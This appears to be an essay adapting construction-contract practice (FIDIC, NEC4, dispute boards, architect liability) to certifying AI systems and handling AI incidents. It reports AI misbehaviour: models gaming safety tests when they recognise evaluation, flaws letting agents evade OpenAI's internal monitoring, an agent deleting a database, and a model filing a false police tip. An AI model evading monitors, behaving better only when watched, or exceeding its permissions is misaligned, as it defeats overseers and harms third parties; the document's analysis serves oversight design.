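Mr Sutcliffe hired a firm of architects to design a house and supervise its construction for £22,368. The builders were slow and their work was poor, and in mid-1964 he ordered them off the site. The architects had issued two interim certificates, in May and July, that included defective work. The member of the firm who supervised the work knew about the defects but had not told the colleague who valued it. The builders won a court judgment for the certified sums, Sutcliffe paid, and the builders then went into liquidation. The parties agreed that his loss was £2,000.

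The architects argued that a certifier who must act fairly between two parties resembles an arbitrator, whom nobody can sue for negligence. The Lords rejected this. Lord Reid explained that an arbitrator decides a dispute on evidence the parties submit, whereas an architect investigates the work and forms an opinion before any dispute exists. The architect's duty to be fair to both builder and client does not make the architect a judge. According to isurv's *Sutcliffe v Chippendale & Edmondson*, the trial judge in the same dispute had held that supervision meant following the progress of the work and taking steps to see that it met the specification.

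An AI certifier would be an investigator of this kind, so under English law its client could sue it for a careless certificate. Sutcliffe could recover because he had hired the architects, but if the developer hires the certifier, the hospital group has no contract with it. Lord Reid left open whether an architect owes the builder anything, and the Court of Appeal later held in *Pacific Associates v Baxter* that the Engineer in that case owed the contractor no duty of care over certificates. A standard form should therefore name the people who may rely on a certificate and give them a direct claim against the certifier.

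### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed onto a crowd at a dance. The accident killed 114 people and injured more than 200.

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway's beams to the lower walkway. Each walkway rested on its own nuts, so the nuts under the upper beams carried only the upper walkway. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other from that beam to the lower walkway. The nuts under the upper beams now carried both walkways, which doubled the load on them.

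The structural engineers' firm reviewed and stamped the fabricator's drawings. Nobody had calculated the strength of the original connection or the changed one. The engineers said they expected the fabricator to design the connection, while the fabricator had treated the engineers' drawings as a finished design. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal laboratory that investigated, found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required, and that the changed one had about half of that. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the engineers.

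The stamp did harm because each firm could take it as proof that the other had done the calculation. The same can happen when a developer replaces a model version. The developer assumes that integrators test their own products, the integrators assume that the developer has tested the model, and a general statement that the new version "passed safety review" reassures everyone. A certificate for an AI system should therefore name each test, the version tested, and the person who ran it. It should also list the questions relevant to the use that nobody has tested.

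### Who could do the job

Six kinds of organisation could plausibly certify AI systems. They differ in what they can see, how free they are to report a bad result, what they know, and who pays them.

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Competence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | Everything the developer has | Weakest; it works for the seller | Strong on the model, weak on each customer's use | Developer |
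| Commercial auditor | Whatever its contract grants | Its client can hire somebody else next year | Strong on records and procedures, uneven on models | Usually the company it audits |
| Nonprofit evaluator, such as METR | From an API to internal code | Takes no fee in recent exercises, but needs the developer's permission | Strong on model behaviour | Mostly donors |
| Government institute | By agreement, often before release | Independent of the seller, but answers to ministers | Strong on security and dangerous capabilities | Taxpayers |
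| EU notified body | Technical documents and tests of the product | Authorised by a member state, but the applicant chooses it | Strong on product law | Product's maker |
| Certification scheme, such as AIUC-1 | The finished product and its maker's controls | Outside auditor, chosen by the applicant | Strong on agent products, weak on the underlying model | Product's maker |

Safety teams already publish detailed assessments of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes an unflattering result: without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, the model refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity tasks at the lowest rate of the models compared. A safety team's evidence is therefore worth having, but the company that wants to release the model also chooses the tests, the thresholds and what to publish.

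The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests leading AI systems before and after release. It had studied more than 30 by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has the skill and no customers to please. But its job is to inform the government and help developers strengthen their safeguards, and it would need a different mandate and many more staff to certify hospital products.

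Notified bodies are organisations that EU countries authorise to check products against EU law before sale. They already assess many medical devices, so one might assess the hospital's assistant if it counts as a device. For most of the other high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, such as recruitment, the provider checks its own system. A notified body also depends on what the applicant can supply, and an integrator cannot hand over the weights of another company's model. Its certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU's Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to inspect the implants themselves.

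AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance. It combines an outside audit of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent. The standard would fit a coding agent such as Cursor, whose maker decides when the agent must ask before deleting something. It fits the base model less well, because the product's maker cannot let the auditor inspect the model.

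In every row except the government institute's, the seller or donors it permits shape the work. In construction, by contrast, the buyer pays the Engineer, and contractors complain that the Engineer favours the buyer. A certifier paid by the seller is worse for safety, since it is more likely to err by passing something that should fail. A standard form could have the developer and its customers appoint the certifier together and pay through a levy included in the price. It could also copy FIDIC's replacement rule, which gives the contractor 42 days' notice of a new Engineer and lets it raise reasonable objections.

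### Auditing inside the developers in 2026

Outside evaluators have long worked mainly through an API, where they can see a model's answers but little of how the company trained or monitors it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For a broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

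During 2026 developers began to give outside evaluators more access. In March, a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, with substantial access to the company's systems and staff. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched, and found that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

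The exercise at OpenAI went deeper. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents. They interviewed about a dozen engineers and researchers and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

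METR found a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents, and another flaw could in principle have let coding agents bypass their restrictions. The researchers estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated those fixes.

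Nobody could have found a setting that disables the monitor just by questioning a model through an API, so the exercise is good evidence that a certifier needs to see code and configuration. But it fell short of certification. Rein and Kaufman looked for weaknesses and did not measure the system against an agreed standard. They examined the system as it was on 21 July, while OpenAI was already changing it. METR also lacked the powers of FIDIC's Engineer, who can order remedial work, test it again and refuse the certificate until it passes.

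In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, gives the terms of its agreement in unusual detail. For six weeks Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing. It approves the staff, decides whether to grant them access beyond what was agreed, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

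These terms are a fair guide to what a certifier can get by asking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, won the right to explain its limits publicly. It had used that right by 4 December, when it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so far that Apollo could not reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A building contractor cannot restrict access in this way, because FIDIC's sub-clause 7.3 gives the employer's people, including the Engineer, access to the site and the places of manufacture at all reasonable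 times. An AI form needs an equivalent clause, with a schedule listing the systems covered and a rule that no certificate is issued if access is refused.

### What a certificate would state

A useful certificate describes one version of one system in one use. For the hospital's assistant it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System | The developer's dated model version, the integrator's prompt version and the connected tools |
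| Use | Answering adult patients' messages about planned surgery; no emergencies |
| Tests | 3,000 attempts at questions about stopping medicines, written by the hospital's anaesthetists; number wrong; who marked them |
| Not tested | Messages in languages other than English |
| Conditions | A nurse approves any answer that tells a patient to stop or continue a medicine; the integrator keeps logs |
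| Expiry | Twelve months, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
| Who may rely on it | The hospital group and the integrator, up to a stated sum |

The number of attempts determines how low an error rate the certifier can state. If the true rate of wrong answers were 1%, the chance of getting *n* answers right in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 attempts. So if the assistant answers all 299 correctly, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. With one wrong answer, the same statement requires 473 attempts. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without an error.

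The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the patients' real ones and that the answers are independent. Even if both assumptions hold, a hospital that sends 20,000 such answers a year could expect up to 200 wrong ones at an error rate of 1%. That is why the example makes a nurse's approval a condition of the certificate.

The certificate should end automatically after certain changes, including a new model version, fine-tuning, a new tool that lets the assistant act on records, and use for patients outside the stated group. Concealing a known failure from the certifier should void it from the start. Other events, such as a serious incident or a bad monthly sample of real answers, should suspend it until the certifier has reviewed the event. A minor edit to the prompt might need only a rerun of the tests, because the integrator will stop reporting such edits if each one requires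 more than that.

The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Its certificates can last up to four or five years, depending on the product. That is reasonable for a machine that doesn't change after it is built, but Xu and Wu's results on three successive OpenAI models show how much can change from one version to the next.

### Models that recognise tests

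An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and current models often notice when it does, whereas a steel beam carries the same load whether or not an inspector is present. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

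Models do not always disclose that they have recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months.

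The value of a certificate depends on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, self-described tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the addition of one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. A certifier who tested Fable 5.2 only with such a line would have found it far more honest than customers would.

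In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and a correct purpose and an incorrect one moved its results in opposite directions. A test score can therefore understate a model's safety as well as overstate it, and nobody can correct for the error without data from real use.

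Developers have not yet measured test awareness well enough for a certifier to rely on their figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limits of its own assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of which way the choices moved or by how much.

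The objection is strongest against certificates for honesty or obedience, where a model could behave well only when watched. It is weaker for the hospital's questions, because a message asking when to stop a blood thinner looks the same in a test as from a patient, and a model that gets it wrong usually lacks the right information. For an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, the certifier should rely less on staged tests. It could examine logs of real work, check that the host's permissions block destructive commands even if the model issues them, and compare test scores with a monthly sample from production. A certificate based partly on external limits remains true even if the model behaves worse than it did in the tests.

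### One model, thousands of deployers

An Engineer certifies one building at a time, but a developer's model may be used in thousands of products. No certifier could inspect them all, or say anything useful about the model that was true across all of them.

In aviation, a regulator certifies the design of an aircraft type once, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The AI equivalent would be one certificate for the model version, covering its safeguards, known failures and security, and another for the integrator's product, covering the prompt, tools and data. The deployer would itself check how the product is used, such as whether the hospital group's nurses actually approve the answers. Each product certificate would name the model certificate it relied on, so a new model version would end the model's certificate and suspend every product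 certificate based on it.

Certifying the model and the product separately also splits the cost. Suppose that certifying a model version costs $1 million and 5,000 integrators use it, so each pays $200 as part of the model's price. If a product certificate costs $40,000, the hospital's integrator can afford it from the $2 million a year it receives under this contract, but a firm that earns $20,000 a year from a shop's chatbot cannot. A standard form should require the product certificate only for uses that could seriously hurt someone, and let integrators rely on the model's certificate and their own tests for other uses.

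A careless certificate for a popular model could mislead every customer at once, which makes it much more serious than the mistake of Sutcliffe's architects, who overvalued work on one house. If the certifier limits its total liability to $10 million and 2,000 hospital groups claim, each gets $5,000. The form has to state whether the limit applies per customer or overall, and few nonprofits could accept a per-customer limit without insurance.

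The organisation that certified a model version should not also decide claims about that version after an accident. It knows the version well, but it would be judging whether something it had passed was faulty. This is the conflict that worried the delegates in London, and here thousands of customers would depend on the decision. A separate body, such as a dispute board, should decide the claim, with the certifier giving evidence.

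## What should a contract require when an AI incident occurs?

A certifier can suspend a certificate after a serious incident only if somebody reports it. In the hospital example, the first person to notice would probably be a nurse, whose employer has no contract with the developer. Construction has two procedures for reporting problems, one to protect a party's right to be paid and the other to prevent the loss.

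### The FIDIC claim

Under sub-clause 20.2 of FIDIC's 2017 books, a party that wants extra time or money because of some event must go through these steps:

1. The party notifies the Engineer as soon as practicable, and no later than 28 days after it became aware of the event or should have become aware of it. The notice describes the event and needs no figures.
2. An Engineer who thinks the notice is late must object within 14 days. Otherwise the notice counts as valid, unless the other party challenges it.
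3. The party keeps contemporary records, meaning records made during the event or immediately afterwards. The Engineer can inspect them and ask for more without accepting that anybody is liable.
4. Within 84 days of the same starting date, the party sends a detailed claim with the facts, the legal basis, the records and the amounts. If the event is still causing loss, updates follow every month.
5. The Engineer seeks agreement and, failing that, makes a determination.

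If an integrator learned of a fault on 1 March, its notice would be due by 29 March and its detailed claim by 24 May. The determination could come as late as 16 August.

A party that misses the first deadline loses the claim entirely, a rule known as a time bar. The 1999 editions imposed it only on contractors, while the 2017 editions also impose it on employers. The 2017 editions soften the rule by letting a late party explain why it was late. The Engineer then considers whether the delay harmed the other side or whether the other side already knew about the event. The trial judge in *Obrascon* thought time bars should be read fairly broadly, because they can destroy otherwise good claims.

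The time bar gives the employer a chance to respond early. An employer who hears about unexpected rock within a month can have it inspected before the contractor removes it, and may decide to move the building. But Aceris Law's *Construction Arbitration Handbook* (2026) reports that project teams often miss these deadlines without knowing that they might lose their claims, and attributes this to poor training and standard forms that nobody adapted to the project. It advises sending a notice as quickly as possible whenever in doubt, which is sensible for each firm but means that everyone receives many more notices.

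### The NEC4 early warning

NEC4, the 2017 edition of the British NEC form, deals with the problem first and any claim later. Clause 15 of its main construction contract applies to the contractor and the project manager, who runs the contract for the client. Each must warn the other as soon as they become aware of anything that could raise the price, delay completion or make the finished works perform worse, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

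The project manager enters each warning in an Early Warning Register. Either the project manager or the contractor can call a meeting, and subcontractors can attend if they would help. The people at the meeting look for ways to avoid or reduce the problem, decide who will do what, and remove matters from the register that no longer need attention. The project manager reissues the register within a week of the meeting.

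If a contractor fails to give a warning that an experienced contractor would have given, the project manager can work out the payment as if the contractor had given it. The contractor then loses only the part of the cost that the warning would have saved.

### Why the two procedures conflict

A warning can damage the claim of the firm that sends it. Suppose the integrator's engineer writes to the developer on 1 March: "We've seen a few odd answers about blood thinners since the update, and they may come from our prompt." A safety team would want that message, but it also proves that the integrator knew about the problem on 1 March, which starts the 28-day notice period, and suggests that the integrator was at fault. A lawyer protecting the claim would wait for more evidence and then write that the developer's update had caused a breach of contract. The developer's lawyers would answer that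 letter, and its engineers might never see it.

NEC4 has the same conflict, because it sets an eight-week time bar on most claims that do not arise from the project manager's instructions. FIDIC's 2017 books also include an advance-warning duty, in sub-clause 8.4, but it has no register and no stated penalty for failing to warn. An AI contract needs both a warning procedure and a claim procedure, and it has to stop the claim procedure from discouraging warnings.

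### Public reporting duties

A contract also has to leave each company enough time to meet its legal reporting duties. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | The rules that define high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
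| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but it supports a legal duty that already applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Took effect in January 2026 |
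| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US task force statement | All AI companies | "Immediately" | Issued on 9 October 2026; names no penalty |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the text as amended to July 2026, starts the reporting period when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so it can start before the provider knows. Suppose a high-risk system for sorting emergency calls contributes to a death. The ambulance service, as deployer, recognises the link on 1 March but doesn't tell the provider until 10 March. The provider's report is due the next day, ten days after the ambulance service became aware. The provider may submit an incomplete first report, but the contract should still require the deployer to notify it within hours.

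The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. The reporting duty is therefore formally in force but will probably apply to almost no systems until late 2027. Orrick adds that systems already on the market by then fall under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them. A new model version might count as such a change, so a contract signed today should say who would report incidents.

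Article 73 might never cover injuries involving the hospital's assistant. If the assistant is a medical device, the article covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and medical device rules cover injuries. If it is not a device, it may not be high-risk, in which case the article would not apply. Article 73 itself also does not require anyone to warn other customers.

Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according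 to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Following the code does not prove compliance, because only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of it, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A patient's death after wrong advice could fall under this duty, but the developer would know of it only if the hospital's report were passed up the chain.

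The two American state laws deal with rarer events. SB 53 covers incidents such as a developer losing control of a frontier model that then injures someone, or harm on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but not a single wrong answer about a blood thinner.

The federal position is less precise. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused government and other systems, for example by submitting 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, remedy the harm and work with the affected organisations, and said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." Its statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), does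 not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name a penalty. More detail may follow in 2027, as the headline of Stan (2026) is *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The statement also leaves open how responsibility divides along the chain. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents determine whether the developer or the organisation using the model is liable for what the model does. Companies that want a usable deadline and a rule on who must act have to write both into their contracts.

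### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In one of the incidents behind that statement, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

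An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to the Philadelphia police, whose system flagged it as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

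Seventy-two of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A contract clause requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about eight days. The rest of the delay came from detection, so an incident clause also has to require someone to check for incidents, for example by reviewing a sample of an agent's actions every week. FIDIC's wording helps because its notice period starts when a party *should* have become aware.

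### An incident clause for the hospital group

In this invented version of the hospital's case, the new model version goes live on 1 June. On 11 June a nurse finds that the assistant has told a patient to stop a blood thinner too late. The clause sets these deadlines, counted from the nurse's discovery:

| Deadline | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Hospital | Switches off answers about medicines and sends those messages to nurses |
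| 2 hours | Hospital | Tells the integrator what happened, when, and whether it is still happening |
| 4 hours | Integrator | Preserves the logs, saves a copy of the prompt, tools and settings, and tells the developer |
| 12 hours | Integrator | Returns to the old model version, or keeps the function off |
| 24 hours | Hospital | Contacts affected patients, starting with the earliest operations |
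| 24 hours | Developer | Tries to reproduce the fault and preserves the version and its own records |
| 48 hours | Developer | Warns other customers who may be affected |
| 3 days | All three | Meet, agree who does what, and enter the fault in a shared register |
| 60 days | Independent investigator | Reports on the cause |
| 28 days after that report | Any party | Gives notice of a claim |

Any party with a legal duty to report the incident must do so by the legal deadline, and the other two must give it the facts in time. The hospital and the developer have no contract with each other, so both contracts must contain the same schedule, and each must let the party outside it enforce that schedule.

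The clause also needs a threshold, since a product with thousands of users produces strange answers every day. The two-hour deadline could apply when an answer has hurt someone or could have caused serious harm, or when wrong answers exceed the limit in the contract. Everything else could go into a monthly list.

The integrator logs, for each answer, the time, the model version, the prompt version, the patient's message, the records the assistant consulted and the answer it gave. The version numbers save the most work in an emergency. If the hospital sends 20,000 answers about medicines a year, it sent about 550 between 1 and 11 June, and staff can read those in a day or two. Without version numbers, they would have to search much further back.

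For agents, the contract should require a fuller log that records every command and who gave the agent permission to run it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. After a loss like PocketOS's, a named person and a stated limit on the agent's access would show who authorised the agent and whether it exceeded that limit.

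Good records also let investigators test explanations. After some of its models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and ran the model again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated could not fully explain the behaviour. An investigator in the hospital case could replay the patients' questions on both model versions, with the integrator's prompt unchanged. This works only if the developer keeps a runnable copy of each version until the investigation ends, even after withdrawing it from sale.

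**Suspension and rollback.** The hospital can switch off all or part of the assistant at any time without proving a fault, and it owes no fees for the suspended part if the investigator finds that a supplier caused the problem. The integrator can suspend the product if it reasonably believes that somebody could be seriously hurt. It can return to the old version without the developer's consent, unless the developer states in writing that the old version has a dangerous security flaw. Except in an emergency or under a government order, the developer can withdraw the new version only after offering a replacement or giving the hospital time to move its messages to nurses, because patients who suddenly get no reply before surgery are also at risk. A suspended function stays off until it passes the tests in its certificate.

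A rollback can destroy evidence. Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. Stopping the harm should not have to wait for that notice, so the clause requires the integrator to save a complete copy of the system before changing anything. Saving a copy first is sensible even where Article 73 doesn't apply.

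The parties should name an independent incident investigator when they sign the contract, and it should not be the organisation that certified the model version. The investigator establishes what happened and reports to all three companies, but does not decide who pays. The companies split the investigator's fee equally at first, and whoever decides the claims can redistribute the cost.

Only the developer knows which other customers use the model version. It must warn those customers as soon as it reproduces the fault, two unrelated customers report it, or the fault seriously hurts somebody. Waiting until the cause is clear could leave other hospitals exposed for the full 60 days allowed for the investigation. The warning describes the wrong answers, the conditions that produce them and a temporary fix, without naming the hospital. Integrators pass it to their own customers within a day.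 The warning also starts the 14-day period in the clause on unforeseeable behaviour.

### Objections to the clause

Lawyers will worry that a prompt report becomes an admission. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, and a contract can go further:

> *Illustration only: incident reports.* A party does not admit anything by reporting an incident. The parties may not use the report against one another as evidence of fault, but they may use logs and other records that exist independently of it. A party that reports on time keeps its right to claim until 28 days after the investigator's final report.

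The last sentence lets an integrator write a frank early warning on the first day without starting the clock on its own claim. The protection is limited, because an injured patient is not bound by a contract they did not sign, and a court may order the companies to hand over the report. Many insurance policies also forbid the customer to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The report form should therefore cover what happened and leave out who was at fault. At least in American federal courts, a rollback cannot be used to prove negligence, because the rules of evidence exclude later safety measures for that purpose.

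The investigator can usually find the cause of a fault like the hospital's by rerunning questions and reading the developer's test results, without seeing the weights or the training data, which developers may object to revealing as trade secrets. If the investigator needs more, the developer can show it under a duty of confidentiality, and the final report can give the conclusion without revealing the secret. Integrators need the same protection, since some will fear that a developer who reads their prompts will build a competing product.

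Patient privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful logs contain health records. The hospital or the integrator can hold the full logs, while the developer receives only the question with identifying details removed, the version number and the settings. This also suits customers that don't let the developer store their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Under such an arrangement, the developer may have few records to use in a later investigation, so someone else must have the duty to keep logs.

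Privacy is also a reason to delete logs early, but incident investigators may need them. If Anthropic had deleted the record of its Philadelphia test after 30 days, the evidence would have disappeared 42 days before anyone looked for it. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A year is a reasonable minimum for the hospital, with access limited to named staff and each use recorded.

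Time bars are hardest on small firms. A large developer has staff who track notices, while an integrator with twelve employees may have nobody who has read the contract since signing it. If that integrator notices the fault on 11 June, tells nobody for 40 days and then claims $80,000 for adapting its product, FIDIC's rule would probably bar the whole claim. If $50,000 of the cost would have arisen even with a prompt warning, NEC4's approach to a missing warning would let the integrator recover that amount but not the $30,000 caused by the delay.

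The NEC approach is also better for safety. Once an integrator has missed a deadline that destroys its claim, the contract gives it no further financial reason to report the incident, and a report might only invite claims against it. If each day of delay instead costs it a little more, it still gains by reporting late.

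## Could a standing dispute board settle disputes about AI failures?

When an integrator reports a fault and claims its $80,000, somebody has to decide whether the developer owes the money. Under FIDIC's Red and Yellow Books, the Engineer decides first, and a party that objects can go to a dispute board, which is one or three neutral people whom both sides appoint and pay. The parties appoint a standing board at the start of the work and an ad hoc board only after a dispute arises.

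### Tunnels and dams

Dispute boards began in the United States on tunnels and dams, where contractors worked on thin margins and often met unexpected ground conditions. *Dispute Boards* (Jones, 2024) describes an early version at the Boundary Dam in the 1960s, where the employer and the contractor each chose two technical experts for a panel that gave non-binding advice.

The first formal dispute board served the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel in Colorado, which went out to bid in August 1975. Glover's *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (2025) reports that the first bore had cost the state's highways department about $50 million in claims. For the second, the department set up a board of two engineers and a lawyer, and only four minor claims followed, the largest for $550,000. The board doesn't account for the whole difference, because the second bore ran beside the first and the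 contractor could learn from what the earlier crews had found in the rock.

Dispute boards spread abroad in 1980 with the El Cajon dam in Honduras, a $775 million project with a Honduran owner, an Italian contractor and a Swiss engineer. The World Bank helped pay for the dam and helped set up the board, and no dispute went to court or arbitration in six years. The Bank later required three-person boards on projects above $50 million that it financed. FIDIC began to add boards to its forms in 1995. By 1999 the board had replaced the Engineer in making the binding decision required before a dispute could go to arbitration, according to Fenwick Elliott.

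### How a FIDIC board works

FIDIC (2017) sets out the procedure in clause 21 and in rules annexed to the contract. Soon after the employer accepts the bid, the parties appoint one or three members to the board. For a board of three, each side picks a member whom the other must approve, and the two sides then agree on a chair. If the parties cannot complete an appointment, an outside person named in the contract makes it. The two sides share the board's fees equally, whereas the employer alone pays the Engineer.

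The board normally visits the site every 70 to 140 days. Pinsent Masons describes these visits and the informal help available under sub-clause 21.3 as part of the board's job of preventing disputes. Mondaq's *What you need to know* explains that the parties must ask for that help together, though the board may invite them to. Requiring a joint request stops one side from getting private advice. The advice binds nobody if the parties later want a formal decision.

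If informal help fails, either party can refer the dispute to the board, which has 84 days to give a decision with reasons. Both sides must comply at once. A party that disagrees with the decision has 28 days to send a notice of dissatisfaction objecting to all or part of it. If neither party sends a notice, the decision becomes final. After a notice, the parties have 28 days to settle before either can start an arbitration that reopens the dispute, and the loser must still comply in the meantime. Under FIDIC (2022), the employer can end the contract if the contractor fails to obey the board and that failure is a material breach.

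For the $80,000 claim that a certifier received in full on 1 March, the developer could refer the certifier's decision to the board as late as 2 August, and the board would have until 25 October to decide. The dispute could therefore take nearly eight months, but if the certifier had found for the integrator, the developer would have owed the money since May.

### What the evidence is worth

Nazzini and Macedo Moreira (2024) carried out the largest study of dispute boards, the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey*, at King's College London. From March to July 2024, they surveyed companies, appointing institutions, funders and people who work with boards. The 213 respondents reported 4,019 boards from 2018 to 2023.

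The evidence is narrower than the number of boards suggests. Five funders reported almost half of the boards, and Nazzini and Macedo Moreira acknowledge that several respondents may have reported the same board. The funders' questionnaire did not cover how disputes ended, so the main result on outcomes comes from 121 individuals and 25 companies. In that group, 67% of the individuals and 72% of the companies said that board decisions went on to litigation or arbitration in no more than 10% of cases. Of the individuals, 65% had sat on a board themselves.

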